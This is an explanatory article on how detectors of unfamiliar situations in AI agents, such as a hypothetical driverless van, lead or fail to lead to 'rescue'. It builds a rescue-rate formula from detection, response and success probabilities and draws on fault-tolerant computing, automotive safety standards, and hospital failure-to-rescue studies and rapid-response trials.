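# Detection and Rescue When AI Agents Meet Unfamiliar Situations

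## Detection, rescue and the steps between them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in an environment, such as a warehouse robot, a driverless car, or a language model that edits files or books flights by calling software tools. Most agents eventually meet a situation unlike those they were trained on, and developers can fit them with a detector, a component that raises an alarm when this seems to be happening. The alarm can prevent harm only if somebody or something acts on it early enough and in the right way. Averting serious harm after the alarm is called *rescue*, a word taken from hospitals, where "failure to rescue" means the death of a patient after a complication.

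A hypothetical driverless delivery van is travelling down a shopping street at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Its developers trained it on millions of street scenes, but none included a man in a tree costume. A man dressed this way steps off the kerb 14 metres ahead. The vision software classifies him as vegetation, and the van keeps going. Half a second later, the detector raises an alarm because the scene resembles nothing in the training data. The brakes come on at once, but the van has already covered 5 metres and needs another 10 to stop, with only 9 left. It hits the man at about 11 km/h, fast enough to break a hip, yet anyone who scored only the detector would count this as a success because the alarm was correct.

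### What counts as unfamiliar

The training distribution is the range of situations from which developers drew an agent's training examples, together with how often each kind occurred. An out-of-distribution (OOD) situation lies outside that range, or so near its edge that the agent learned little about it. Developers often assume that the data an agent meets in use will come from the training distribution. Engineers call this the closed-world assumption, and it fails on a street, where OOD situations occur daily.

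In their review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use traffic signs to show that "unfamiliar" covers several different things. Developers of a driverless car state the conditions in which they claim it is safe, called its operational design domain. If they built the car for Europe, a Chinese sign falls outside that domain. A rare European sign falls inside it, but the training set may contain too few pictures of the sign for the car's model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that has enough pictures, because of how the developers set up the training. Hodge and colleagues count all of these as out of distribution in one sense or another. A detector that compares new images with the training images has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign. It is much less likely to flag the last case, because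 the image looks ordinary and only the model's answer is wrong.

The most common kind of change is a *covariate shift*, in which the distribution p(x) of the agent's observations x changes while p(y|x), the relation between an observation and the correct answer y, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. They also list system faults among the causes, such as a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that works in Fahrenheit. This is a *silent fault*, a wrong result that arrives in the expected form with no error message, since 20 is a plausible temperature on either scale.

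Unfamiliar situations can also be harmless. A parade float parked in a side street may be less familiar to the van than the man in the tree costume, but it poses no danger to anyone.

### How researchers score a detector

A detector gives each input a score, and a higher score means the input looks less like the training data. Developers pick a threshold, and every score at or above it raises an alarm. In most research on detectors, a false alarm is an alarm on a familiar input. Someone who cares about harm would also count an alarm on an unfamiliar but harmless input, such as the parade float, so the same detector can have two quite different false-alarm rates.

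Suppose a researcher tests the van's detector on 20 unfamiliar street scenes and 100 familiar ones, with these results:

| Score | Unfamiliar scenes | Familiar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 70 |

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a random unfamiliar scene scores higher than a random familiar one, with a tie counting as half. Pairing each of the 20 unfamiliar scenes with each of the 100 familiar ones gives 2,000 pairs. The ten unfamiliar scenes that scored 9 rank above all 100 familiar ones, which accounts for 1,000 pairs. The nine that scored 6 rank above 90 each, which adds 810, and the one that scored 2 ranks above 70. The total is 1,880 out of 2,000, an AUROC of 0.94. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

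AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a working detector uses only one. Another common score is therefore the false-positive rate at 95% recall, where recall is the share of unfamiliar cases that raise an alarm. To catch 95% of them here, or 19 out of 20, the threshold has to be 6. At that threshold, 10 of the 100 familiar scenes also raise an alarm, so the score is 10% (lower is better).

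When unfamiliar scenes are rare, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent means that most alarms are false. If the van scores 100,000 scenes and 100 of them are unfamiliar, it raises 95 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. Raising the threshold to 8 would remove every false alarm in the test sample, but it would also miss half of the unfamiliar scenes.

Neither score takes time into account, so the amount of warning a detector gives has to be measured separately. An image of the man at 14 metres and an image of him at the bumper each count as one unfamiliar scene. A detector that flags only the second can still score well if the test set contains many images like it.

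### From onset to outcome

*Onset* is the moment from which a situation will end in harm unless something changes. For the van, this is when the man steps off the kerb. The *last recoverable moment* is the latest time at which the available response can still prevent the harm. Braking takes 10 of the 14 metres, so that moment comes after 4 metres, 0.4 seconds from onset, and the alarm at 0.5 seconds is too late. If the van could also steer round him in 8 metres, the last recoverable moment would move to 0.6 seconds and the same alarm would be in time. Whether a detector is fast enough therefore depends on which response it is meant to trigger.

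A timely warning still has to lead to a response, such as a stop, a new plan, a repair, a call to a human operator, or a *fallback policy*, which is a simpler and more cautious way of acting that takes over after an alarm. Hodge and colleagues say developers should plan the response at the deployment stage, including the immediate actions that follow an alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix its cause. Without such a plan, the alarm may go into a log file that an engineer doesn't open until the evening, or reach a remote operator who is busy with another van.

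Then the response has to work. The van may swerve in time but hit a cyclist. A fallback policy that halves the speed may work well in fog but be useless when a man is 14 metres away.

Rescue means that serious harm is averted after onset, whether or not the agent finishes its job. *Task recovery* means that the agent completes the task correctly despite the problem. If the van stops a metre short of the man and waits there until a technician arrives, that is rescue without task recovery, because the man is unhurt but the parcels are late. If the van waits for him to cross and then completes its deliveries, it achieves both. A van that hit him and still delivered the parcels would pass a test that checks only for delivery.

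Task recovery corresponds to reliability and rescue to safety, a distinction that engineers who study dependable computers have made for decades. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, defines reliability as "continuity of correct service" and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. It lists "safe shutdown" among the symptoms of failure, since a system that has shut down no longer does what it is for.

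Stopping is an action, and whether it amounts to a rescue depends on where the agent stops. A van that halts on a level crossing has made matters worse. A language-model agent that halts halfway through moving customer records from one database to another may leave some records in neither. A van that brakes for the parade float has stopped safely, but this isn't a rescue because there was no onset to be rescued from.

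### The rescue rate

The *rescue rate* R is the share of onsets that end in rescue. A short formula connects it to the steps above:

R = d·a·s + (1 − d·a)·u

Here d is the chance that a warning comes before the last recoverable moment, a is the chance that a response follows a timely warning, and s is the chance that the response works. u is the chance that things turn out well without a response, as when the man looks up and jumps back. The first term covers the onsets in which a timely warning led to a response. The second covers those with no timely warning and those in which nobody acted on a timely warning.

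If d = 0.9, a = 0.6, s = 0.5 and u = 0.1, a timely warning leads to a response in 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of onsets. Half of those responses work, so 27% of onsets end in recovery after a response. A tenth of the remaining 46% recover without help, adding 4.6%. The total rescue rate is 31.6%, even though the detector gives timely warning in 90% of onsets. The table below shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

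| Change | Rescue rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31.6% |
| Timely warnings more often (d = 0.99) | 33.8% |
| A timely warning every time (d = 1) | 34.0% |
| Responses follow more often (a = 0.9) | 42.4% |
| Responses work more often (s = 0.8) | 47.8% |

Cutting missed warnings by nine tenths raises the rescue rate by only about two percentage points, and even a perfect detector leaves two thirds of onsets without rescue. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the last two rows, because a and s had more room to rise. Per percentage point of improvement, the gains are 0.24 points for d, 0.36 for a and 0.54 for s. This order depends on the starting values, and an agent with excellent responses and a poor detector would gain most from a better detector.

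Rearranging the formula brings out something less obvious:

R = u + d·a·(s − u)

Warnings help only to the extent that responding works better than doing nothing. If s is smaller than u, every improvement in detection lowers the rescue rate. This could happen if the van's emergency swerve is more dangerous than carrying on and trusting the man to jump.

The formula assumes that u is the same with and without a warning, but it may differ. Detectors tend to catch conspicuous trouble, which bystanders also notice, and the cases they miss may be milder or more severe than the rest. Suppose the missed cases are milder and end well 30% of the time, while cases with ignored warnings still end well 10% of the time. The rescue rate is then 33.6% when d is 0.9, and raising d to 0.99 lifts it only to 34.0%. If the missed cases were more severe than the rest, the better detector would raise the rescue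 rate by more than the formula suggests.

The product d·a·s does not require the steps to be independent, as long as each probability is measured only on the cases that got through the step before. An evaluator therefore has to measure s on responses to timely warnings, and cannot take it from a separate test of the braking system. Predicting the effect of a better detector is less reliable than measuring it, because the extra onsets it catches are likely to be harder ones, caught with less time to spare, so s may fall as d rises.

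False alarms do not appear in the formula, because R counts only onsets. A van that brakes for every shadow could have a high rescue rate and make no deliveries. False alarms do have an indirect effect when operators who have sat through thousands of them stop reacting, which lowers a.

### Coverage in fault-tolerant computing

Designers of fault-tolerant computers have long worked on this problem. In 1969 Bouricius, Carter and Schneider, three researchers at IBM, were studying machines that switch in a spare part when a working one fails, and they used the term *coverage* for how often the switch succeeds. Avižienis and colleagues treat its introduction as the major event in the mathematical modelling of reliability in that period, though some engineers date the idea to a 1967 report by Roth and colleagues. *Dependability analysis of fault-tolerant systems*, a survey by Bobbio (1990), formally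 defines coverage as the probability of surviving a failure without irreparable damage. *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, by Dugan and Trivedi (1989), defines it more simply as the probability that a system recovers when a fault occurs, which is very nearly the rescue rate. Coverage in this sense is easy to confuse with "fault coverage" in chip manufacturing, which is the percentage of faults that a test detects.

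A simple calculation shows why coverage mattered. Suppose a system has two identical units, each with a 1% chance of failing during a mission, and either can do the work alone. If the system survives every single-unit failure, it fails only when both units do, in one mission in 10,000. If coverage is 95%, however, one in twenty single-unit failures brings down the whole system. Single-unit failures happen in about 2% of missions, so this adds about one system failure per 1,000 missions. The system now fails about eleven times as often, and nearly all of its failures come from unsuccessful recoveries. Arnold (1973), in *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model*, reached the same conclusion for duplicated systems that undergo repair, where even a small number of critical single faults may severely shorten the time to system failure.

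In *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems*, Bavuso (1979) of NASA split coverage into three processes: detecting the fault, isolating it to a replaceable unit, and recovering. Analysts usually treated a failure of any one of them as a failure of the system, which amounts to setting u to zero. In a model of a flight-control computer, Bavuso reported, adding two spare memory modules surprisingly raised the calculated chance of system failure. More modules meant more faults, and the model treated a second fault during recovery from the first as fatal. Bavuso said this assumption was too harsh for the real machine, and relaxing it would have favoured the spares. Still, the result shows that recovery takes time and that things can go wrong during it.

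Recovery can also do damage. Dugan and Trivedi compared trying to recover from a fault, in case it was temporary, with discarding the affected component. Unless error detection was nearly perfect, attempting recovery could make the system less reliable, because a fault that was still present might later cause an undetected error. This is a hardware example of s falling below u.

Engineers measure coverage through *fault injection*, which means causing faults on purpose and observing the results. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, sorted the results of such experiments by what followed each injected fault. Some faults never became active, and they excluded these when measuring how the system handled errors. The system either detected or missed the errors that active faults produced. It tolerated some of the detected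 errors and failed on the rest.

Some of the missed errors also did no apparent harm. These correspond to u, and Arlat and colleagues warn that they are hard to interpret. Another, unobserved mechanism may have removed the error, or the fault may still be present and able to cause harm later. A test of an AI agent that ends too early will have the same problem, because it will attribute a rescue to luck when no rescue has happened yet.

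They also made coverage a function of time. C(t) is the probability that a chosen event, such as "the system has signalled the error", has occurred by time t after the fault. It is estimated as the fraction of experiments in which the event has occurred by then. The curve rises and usually levels off below 1, because the system never handles some faults properly. For the van, the event would be "the brakes are on", and the chances of the man in the tree costume depend on C(0.4 seconds) rather than on where the curve levels off.

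### The time budget in car safety

Car makers have a name for this deadline. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines the *fault-tolerant time interval* as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. As *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) explains, safety mechanisms must both detect the fault and react to it within that limit:

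detection time + reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

The chip maker Texas Instruments applies the rule in a safety manual for one of its microcontrollers. The microcontroller has to detect a fault, respond and enter a safe state before the interval runs out. Detection time depends partly on how often the system checks itself, a period the standard calls the diagnostic test interval. For example, if a power steering fault becomes hazardous after 200 milliseconds and shutting off the motor takes 80, a self-test every 100 milliseconds leaves 20 milliseconds to spare in the worst case. With a self-test every 150 milliseconds, the motor could shut off 30 milliseconds too late, even if the test finds every fault.

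Engineers largely decide for themselves how to divide the interval between detection and reaction. The standard calls for an appropriate division but gives very little guidance on how to make one, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019). For the van, the division is easier to work out in metres, because braking slows its approach to the hazard. The van needs 5 metres for detection and 10 for braking, but only 14 are available.

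The standard also allows for luck. In its guidelines to ISO 26262, ISO (2018) notes that a hazard does not necessarily lead to an accident. That depends on whether anyone is exposed to it at the time and whether the people involved can control the outcome. Much of u in the formula above comes from these two factors.

The interval is harder to use for unfamiliar situations because the guidelines deal with malfunctions and state that they do not address the "nominal performance" of a system. In the carnival street, the camera, computer and brakes all worked as designed, but the training data had no walking trees.

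The other difficulty is determining when the interval starts and ends. Car engineers can record when a fault occurred, but *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that they use subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. An unfamiliar situation may not even have a recorded fault to mark the start, and two reasonable observers could place the onset at the man's first step or at the moment he turned towards the kerb. In a staged test, the experimenter chooses the moment of onset, but still has to find the last recoverable moment by calculation or by repeating the run and triggering the response slightly later each time until it fails.

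## Hospital records: deaths after complications

In a surgical ward, onset is usually a complication after an operation, such as bleeding, pneumonia or respiratory failure. Hospitals record both complications and deaths, so researchers can approximate a rescue rate for tens of thousands of patients.

Silber and colleagues (1992), in *Hospital and patient characteristics associated with death after surgery*, introduced the measure. They studied 5,972 patients covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly serves people aged 65 and over. All had a planned operation to remove the gallbladder or part of the prostate. The study compared three rates:

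- death rate = deaths ÷ all patients
- complication rate = patients with a complication ÷ all patients
- failure-to-rescue rate = deaths among patients with a complication ÷ patients with a complication

If a complication counts as the onset and only death counts as harm, the failure-to-rescue rate equals 1 − R, where R is the rescue rate. A patient who survives with brain damage then counts as rescued.

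The chance of a complication depended mainly on the patient. Once a patient had a complication, the chance of death depended more on the hospital and less on how ill the patient had been on admission. The overall death rate reflected both patient and hospital factors.

### Similar complications, different death rates

Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick (2009), in *Variation in hospital mortality associated with inpatient surgery*, asked why surgical patients die at higher rates in some hospitals than in others. Using the records of 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery between 2005 and 2007, they ranked the hospitals by risk-adjusted death rate and divided them into five groups. The death rate was 3.5% in the lowest-mortality group and 6.9% in the highest.

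Complications were about as common in the lowest-mortality hospitals as in the highest, so their frequency explains little of the difference in deaths. Complications of any kind affected 26.9% of patients in the lowest-mortality hospitals and 24.6% in the highest, while major complications affected 16.2% and 18.2%. After a major complication, 12.5% of patients died in the lowest-mortality hospitals and 21.4% in the highest. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the study, both groups of hospitals performed a similar mix of operations, so riskier types of surgery are unlikely to explain the gap.

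The same three researchers found a wider gap among Medicare patients who had one of six major operations, such as replacing a heart valve or removing the pancreas. The complication rate was 36.4% in the worst fifth of hospitals and 32.7% in the best fifth, while the failure-to-rescue rates were 16.7% and 6.8%, respectively. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all patients who died after a complication, about 6.1% in the worst hospitals and 2.2% in the best. Matching the best hospitals' complication rate alone would have lowered the worst hospitals' share from 6.1% to 5.5%, while matching their failure-to-rescue rate alone would have lowered it to 2.5%.

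Both studies sorted hospitals by deaths before comparing them, which makes part of the result unavoidable. If two groups of hospitals have similar complication rates but very different death rates, deaths per complication will almost certainly differ too. The real discovery was how similar the complication rates were. Sorting by deaths also exaggerates the gap, because the worst group includes hospitals that had unusually many deaths by chance.

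A later study by the same team, *Hospital Volume and Failure to Rescue With High-risk Surgery* (2011), largely avoids these problems because it sorted hospitals by how many operations they did. It covered 37,865 Medicare patients who had surgery for cancer of the stomach, pancreas or oesophagus. Complication rates were again close, at 42.7% in the hospitals that did the fewest operations and 38.9% in those that did the most. Failure to rescue was 30.3% in the first group and 13.1% in the second.

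### One rate for several kinds of failure

In its summary of the 2009 study by Ghaferi and colleagues, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) explains failure to rescue as "failure to recognize and treat complications". This combines recognition and treatment, which an engineer would want to separate. The measure counts deaths after a complication regardless of what went wrong. The same total includes a patient who dies of internal bleeding that nobody noticed, one who dies because the nurse noticed but couldn't get a doctor to come, and one who dies despite prompt and expert surgery.

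Suppose that 60% of patients with a complication would survive without any response. Hospital A spots half of its complications in time and saves every patient it treats. Hospital B spots and treats all of them, but only 80% of its treated patients survive. Hospital C spots every complication and saves every patient it treats, but half the time nobody responds to the call. All three hospitals have a failure-to-rescue rate of 20%. Better monitoring could reduce hospital A's rate to zero but would not change the rate at B or C.

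Real studies also have difficulty separating late detection from late intervention, because a death rate doesn't distinguish them. *Impact of Residents' Mass Resignation in Cardiovascular Surgery* (2026) looked at heart and blood-vessel operations in a hospital system that had lost its trainee doctors. Deaths within 30 days did not rise, and unadjusted failure-to-rescue rates showed no significant change, but after adjustment for other risk factors, the trainees' absence predicted failure to rescue. The study suggests that staff may have detected problems late or intervened late.

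Records from many hospitals can show which features are associated with better rescue, such as more nurses per patient. *Characterizing rescue performance in a tertiary care medical center* (McGrath, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2021) argues that such records give little insight into how to make a rescue system work. It instead analyses four years of emergency calls at one US hospital. Most were requests for a critical-care nurse to come to the bedside, and these peaked just after shift changes. Incoming staff may have noticed problems their colleagues had got used to, or the handover may have left the wards short of help. Either way, the pattern points to a particular step in the process, the shift change.

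### Signs on the chart, but no call

Many hospitals have a rapid response team, which ward staff can call when a patient's vital signs cross set limits. *Documenting Rapid Response System afferent limb failure and associated patient outcomes* (Trinkle and Flabouris, 2011) covers six months of records, with 575 events in 443 patients: 35 cardiac arrests, 145 unplanned admissions to intensive care and 395 calls to the team. In 131 of these events (22.8%), the patient had met the calling criteria in the previous 24 hours but nobody had called the team.

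In these cases, somebody had taken the reading and written it on the chart. The failure came later, when either nobody understood what the reading meant or somebody did and still didn't call for help.

The chance that staff ignore a warning cannot be estimated from this study, so the 22.8% figure does not imply that *a*, the chance that a response follows a timely warning, is about 77%. The study started from events and looked backwards. It left out patients who met the criteria, got no call and recovered anyway, and it counted the team's calls as events. To measure *a*, researchers would have to start with every patient who met the criteria and follow them forwards.

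The effect on survival is also uncertain. Hospital mortality was 39.3% among patients with a missed call and 37.2% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the patients who met the criteria in more than one time period without a call, 52.5% died, compared with 31.9% of those who met them in only one. Some of them may have died because of the delay, but sicker patients also tend to meet the criteria for longer, and the comparison includes only 109 patients.

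### Why staff who notice do not get help

*A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting* (Ede, Jeffs and colleagues, 2019) is based on 55 hours of observation on 12 wards in one British hospital trust. The wards used an early warning score, which is the closest thing a ward has to an AI agent's detector. Each vital sign gets points for how far it is from normal, and the total determines what staff should do.

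Staff did not always follow the plan. One nurse was unaware of her patient's high score. Others knew about a high score but did nothing, because "that is usual for the patient". Staff did not always report an abnormal score again if it stayed at the same level. Another nurse told a doctor about some abnormal readings after learning what the observers were interested in, so staff may have been more diligent than usual while the observers were there.

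Responsibility was another problem. According to one patient's notes, staff detected a fall in the patient's oxygen level at 11 pm and called a junior doctor, who said to call intensive care. Intensive care said to call the ear, nose and throat team, who didn't answer. Intensive care eventually came at the junior doctor's request, but the two departments then disagreed about whether the patient needed a tracheostomy, an opening in the neck to breathe through.

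*Human factors in escalating acute ward care* (Ede, Petrinic and colleagues, 2021) pooled 24 qualitative studies from several countries. In 13, heavy workloads and low staffing made it harder to detect deterioration and get help. In eight, a warning score helped staff make their case, particularly when the caller and the doctor didn't know each other. Callers who used non-medical language or gave disorganized reports had more trouble being believed.

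A warning score could also delay help for some patients. Staff in 16 of the studies noticed signs that the scores do not include, such as a change in skin colour or personality, but found it hard to persuade anyone to come when the score was below the threshold. An alarm that helps with the cases it catches may therefore make people slower to act on the ones it misses. If an agent's human supervisors react the same way, installing a detector could lower *u*, the chance of a good outcome without a warning.

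Fear also affects how nurses respond. Massey, Chaboyer and Anderson (2016), in *What factors influence ward nurses' recognition of and response to patient deterioration?*, reviewed 17 studies and considered recognizing deterioration separately from responding to it. Recognition depended on factors such as how well nurses assessed and knew the patient, and response depended on teamwork, access to support and the nurses' own emotions. In one interview study, nurses described resisting and hesitating before calling the emergency team. In simulated emergencies, nurses became more anxious as the patient got worse, and their performance appeared to suffer.

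Interviews and observation can reveal reasons like these, but they don't reliably show how often each one leads to a death, so nobody can use them to work out *d*, *a* and *s* for a hospital.

### Recognise, relay, react

A systematic review by Burke, Downey and Almoudaris (2022), *Failure to rescue deteriorating patients*, divides the process into three steps. Staff must recognise the complication, relay the information to the care team, and react promptly and appropriately.

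This division is close to the formula for the rescue rate. Recognising a complication in time corresponds to *d*, and reporting it is part of *a*. The last step involves both *a* and *s*, because a doctor who never comes lowers *a*, while one who comes promptly but gives the wrong drug lowers *s*.

Each step has its own remedies. *Post-Operative Care of the Cancer Patient* (Morrison-Jones and West, 2023) gives early warning scores as an example for recognition. For relaying, it suggests that callers give the situation, background, assessment and recommendation, in that order. For reaction, it points to specialist critical-care teams. AHRQ PSNet, the agency's patient-safety website, adds agreed response times and team rehearsals with simulated cases.

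Facilities matter too, because staff can recognise a complication immediately and tell the right person but still have nowhere to send the patient. Morrison-Jones and West describe a study of surgery in 82 countries that looked at recovery areas, critical care and round-the-clock access to scanners. Among hospitals in the low-income groups, those with such facilities had seven to ten fewer deaths per 100 major complications.

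An AI agent that hands over to a remote operator, like staff on a hospital ward, needs to relay what is wrong, how urgent it is and who is responsible for acting. This step is easy to overlook because a detector that triggers the agent's own brakes has almost nothing to relay.

### Patient mix and the count of complications

Hospitals may have worse rescue rates because their patients are harder to save. *Association of Frailty With Failure to Rescue* found that frailer patients had more complications and were more likely to die of them, after both low-risk and high-risk operations. In the 2011 study by Ghaferi and colleagues, 17.0% of oesophagus patients at the hospitals doing the fewest operations had three or more other illnesses, compared with 8.5% at the hospitals doing the most. The researchers adjusted for other illnesses, age, sex, race and urgency, but warned that patients may have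 differed in ways the records did not capture.

The failure-to-rescue rate also depends on how many complications a hospital finds, because the denominator is the number of patients with a complication. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 patients with a serious complication, of whom 20 die. One of them also tests everybody for minor infections and finds 100 more patients with a complication, none of whom die. Its failure-to-rescue rate is 10% and the other hospital's is 20%, although the same number of people died in each.

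*Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery* (2026) cites a US study in which hospitals that reported following more safety practices detected more complications and had lower failure-to-rescue rates. The paper concludes that complication rates may be distorted by how hard a hospital looks for complications, and that failure to rescue may be a better guide to performance. But complications are the denominator of the failure-to-rescue rate, so looking harder distorts that rate too. The hospitals that reported more safety practices may have had lower rates because they were better at saving patients, or because they counted more patients who were never in danger.

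The 2011 study's figures allow a rough estimate of how large the effect of miscounting could be. The hospitals that did the fewest operations recorded surgical-site infections in 6.7% of patients, and 28.9% of those infected patients died. At the hospitals that did the most, the figures were 8.9% and 8.6%. Suppose that infections were equally common in both groups and the low-volume hospitals missed some mild ones. Adding the missing patients as survivors lowers these hospitals' death rate to about 22%, which removes roughly a third of the gap. To remove all of it, they would have to have missed about 70% of their infections. The same calculation for bleeding, where the death rates were 23.1% and 14.9%, removes about two thirds of the gap. Miscounting could therefore explain much of the gap for bleeding but far less of it for infections.

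Researchers can reduce the problem by counting only serious complications, but they have not agreed on a list. According to *Failure-to-rescue in surgical practice* (2026), a recent review found that 295 studies used 131 different complications in their definitions. *Failure to Rescue After Surgery for Pancreatic Cancer* (2025) warns that comparisons between hospitals can reverse if the hospitals use different definitions. It favours counting complications serious enough to need an intervention, because a broad list dilutes the rate with minor ones.

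That rule has its own drawback, because it uses the response to decide what counts as an onset. A patient who dies after an untreated complication still counts, since death is the highest grade on the usual severity scale, but one who recovers untreated may be left out. The rule can therefore understate *u*, the share of cases that turn out well without help.

Which deaths are counted also matters. Silber, Romano, Rosen and colleagues (2007), in *Failure-to-rescue*, compared three definitions and found the original one, which counts all deaths, the most reliable and valid. A narrower definition can miss many deaths. Multiplying the published rates in the 2009 study suggests that only about 3.9 of the 6.9 deaths per 100 patients at the highest-mortality hospitals followed a recorded major complication. The other patients who died may have had a lesser complication or an unrecorded one.

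### Medicare's version of the measure

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, has adopted a new failure-to-rescue measure for its hospital reporting programme. CMS's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting (IQR) Program* (2024) defines it as "the probability of death given a postoperative complication", adjusted for patients' risk. The new measure replaces one that covered only deaths after "serious treatable complications". According to Murphy's *CMS Failure to Rescue quality measure financial impact hitting soon* (2026), it applies to adults admitted for general, orthopaedic or cardiovascular surgery and counts deaths within 30 days of their first operation.

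The first reporting period ran from July 2023 to June 2025. CMS (2025) lists the measure among those required for hospitals' payment update in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. This programme ties payment to reporting, not to the score. The measure is also part of TEAM, a separate Medicare payment model. Early in 2026, the California Hospital Association (2026) noted that the measure's results had not yet appeared on Care Compare, CMS's public website. CMS's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Public Reporting Preview Quick Reference Guide* (2026) lists an October release for patient-safety results covering the same two years of discharges, but does not name the rescue measure.

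CMS combines hospital claims with Medicare's own death records and uses a fixed 30-day window, so a hospital cannot improve its score by discharging patients who are about to die. But the data on complications come from the claims hospitals submit. A hospital that records mild complications more thoroughly could improve its score without saving any more patients, unless the list of eligible complications or the risk adjustment prevents it.

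## Hospital trials: adding alarms and response teams

Hospitals differ widely in how often patients die after a complication, but their records cannot show whether adding an alarm or a response team would save more patients at a particular hospital. Researchers have tested both by introducing them for some hospitals, wards or patients but not others.

### The two limbs of a rapid response system

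A *rapid response system* brings expert help to patients on ordinary wards before they reach a crisis. Older emergency teams came only after a patient's heart had stopped. In 1989 Liverpool Hospital in Sydney introduced the first team meant to come earlier, according to *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a systematic review.

Clinicians divide the system into two limbs. The *afferent limb* covers recognising a deteriorating patient and calling for help. The *efferent limb* is the team that comes to the bedside, usually nurses and doctors trained in critical care, and the treatment they give. Two other components, administration and quality improvement, keep both limbs working.

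AHRQ's *Rapid Response Systems* (2019) lists typical criteria for calling a response team, including a heart rate above 140 or below 40 beats a minute, oxygen saturation below 90% despite extra oxygen, and a sudden change in mental state. Staff may also call simply because they are very worried about a patient.

In the formula for the rescue rate, the afferent limb determines *d*, the chance of a timely warning, and much of *a*, the chance that a response follows. The efferent limb determines the rest of *a* and all of *s*, the chance that the response works.

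### MERIT: more calls, similar outcomes

In the MERIT trial, Hillman, Chen, Cretikos and colleagues (2005) randomly chose 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team, while the other 11 carried on as usual. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* gives the results for the six months after the teams started work:

| Per 1,000 admissions | Without the new team | With the new team |
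|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Main outcome (any of the three below) | 5.86 | 5.31 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive-care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Calls nearly tripled. Every outcome was slightly better in the hospitals with teams, but all of these differences could easily be due to chance.

One possible reason is that staff still didn't call the team often enough. They called it for only 30% of the patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care. This figure probably understates how often staff called, because it leaves out patients whom the team treated successfully on the ward.

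The main outcome may have hidden some of the teams' benefit because it counted unplanned admissions to intensive care as bad, though moving a patient there is often the right response. About four fifths of the bad outcomes in the hospitals with teams included such an admission. A team that found more patients in time and moved them all to intensive care could have saved lives and still made the main outcome worse.

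Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths also fell over time in the two groups of hospitals combined, so something other than the new teams may have been improving care. If the researchers had only compared hospitals before and after they introduced a team, they would probably have credited the team with all of the improvement.

Chen, Bellomo, Flabouris and colleagues (2009) later analyzed the MERIT data in *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* and found that earlier calls were associated with fewer cardiac arrests. This fits the idea that a team helps when staff use it. It is weaker evidence than the trial, because the researchers assigned teams at random but did not control who called early. Hospitals where staff call early may also have more nurses or better training, either of which could prevent arrests without the team's help.

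Part of the link between early calls and fewer cardiac arrests may be arithmetic. A call is early only if the patient's heart has not yet stopped. If researchers measure early calls as a share of all emergency calls, a hospital with few arrests will tend to have a high share of early calls, regardless of why it has few arrests.

### One alert, two recipients

Two trials at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis tested using a computer program to identify patients at risk of needing intensive care. Both took place on the same eight medical wards. The program calculated each patient's risk from 36 variables, such as breathing rate and blood pressure, over the previous 24 hours. The trials differed mainly in who received the program's alerts.

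The first, *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013), randomly chose four of eight wards to receive alerts. On those wards, the program paged the charge nurse, who manages the ward during a shift. The nurse was supposed to assess the patient and phone the responsible doctor, or call the rapid response team if the patient was already much worse. On the other four wards, the program stored its alerts without showing them to anyone.

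The alerts identified patients at higher risk. Of those with an alert, 10.4% died in hospital, compared with 1.2% of the rest. Half of the alerts that preceded an intensive-care transfer came at least 25.5 hours ahead. In earlier data the program had an AUROC of 0.88, but the developers set the threshold high to limit alerts to one or two per ward per day. At that threshold it flagged only 41% of the patients who went to intensive care, and 85% of the patients it flagged never went.

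Paging the nurse made no detectable difference to patients. Bailey and colleagues did not check whether the nurses phoned the doctors or whether the calls changed anyone's treatment. Some nurses may already have known that the patient was ill and so learned nothing new from the page.

The second trial, *A Randomized Trial of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014), sent the alerts to the rapid response team's nurse, who had no other patients to look after and was told to respond within 20 minutes. It randomised individual patients, sending the nurse the alerts for 286 and hiding the alerts for 285. The table gives both trials' outcomes for patients who triggered an alert.

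| Outcome | Charge nurse paged | Alert hidden | Response team alerted | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to intensive care | 16% | 14% | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Died in hospital | 11% | 10% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Median stay (days) | 7.1 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Discharged to long-term care | – | – | 26.9% | 26.3% |
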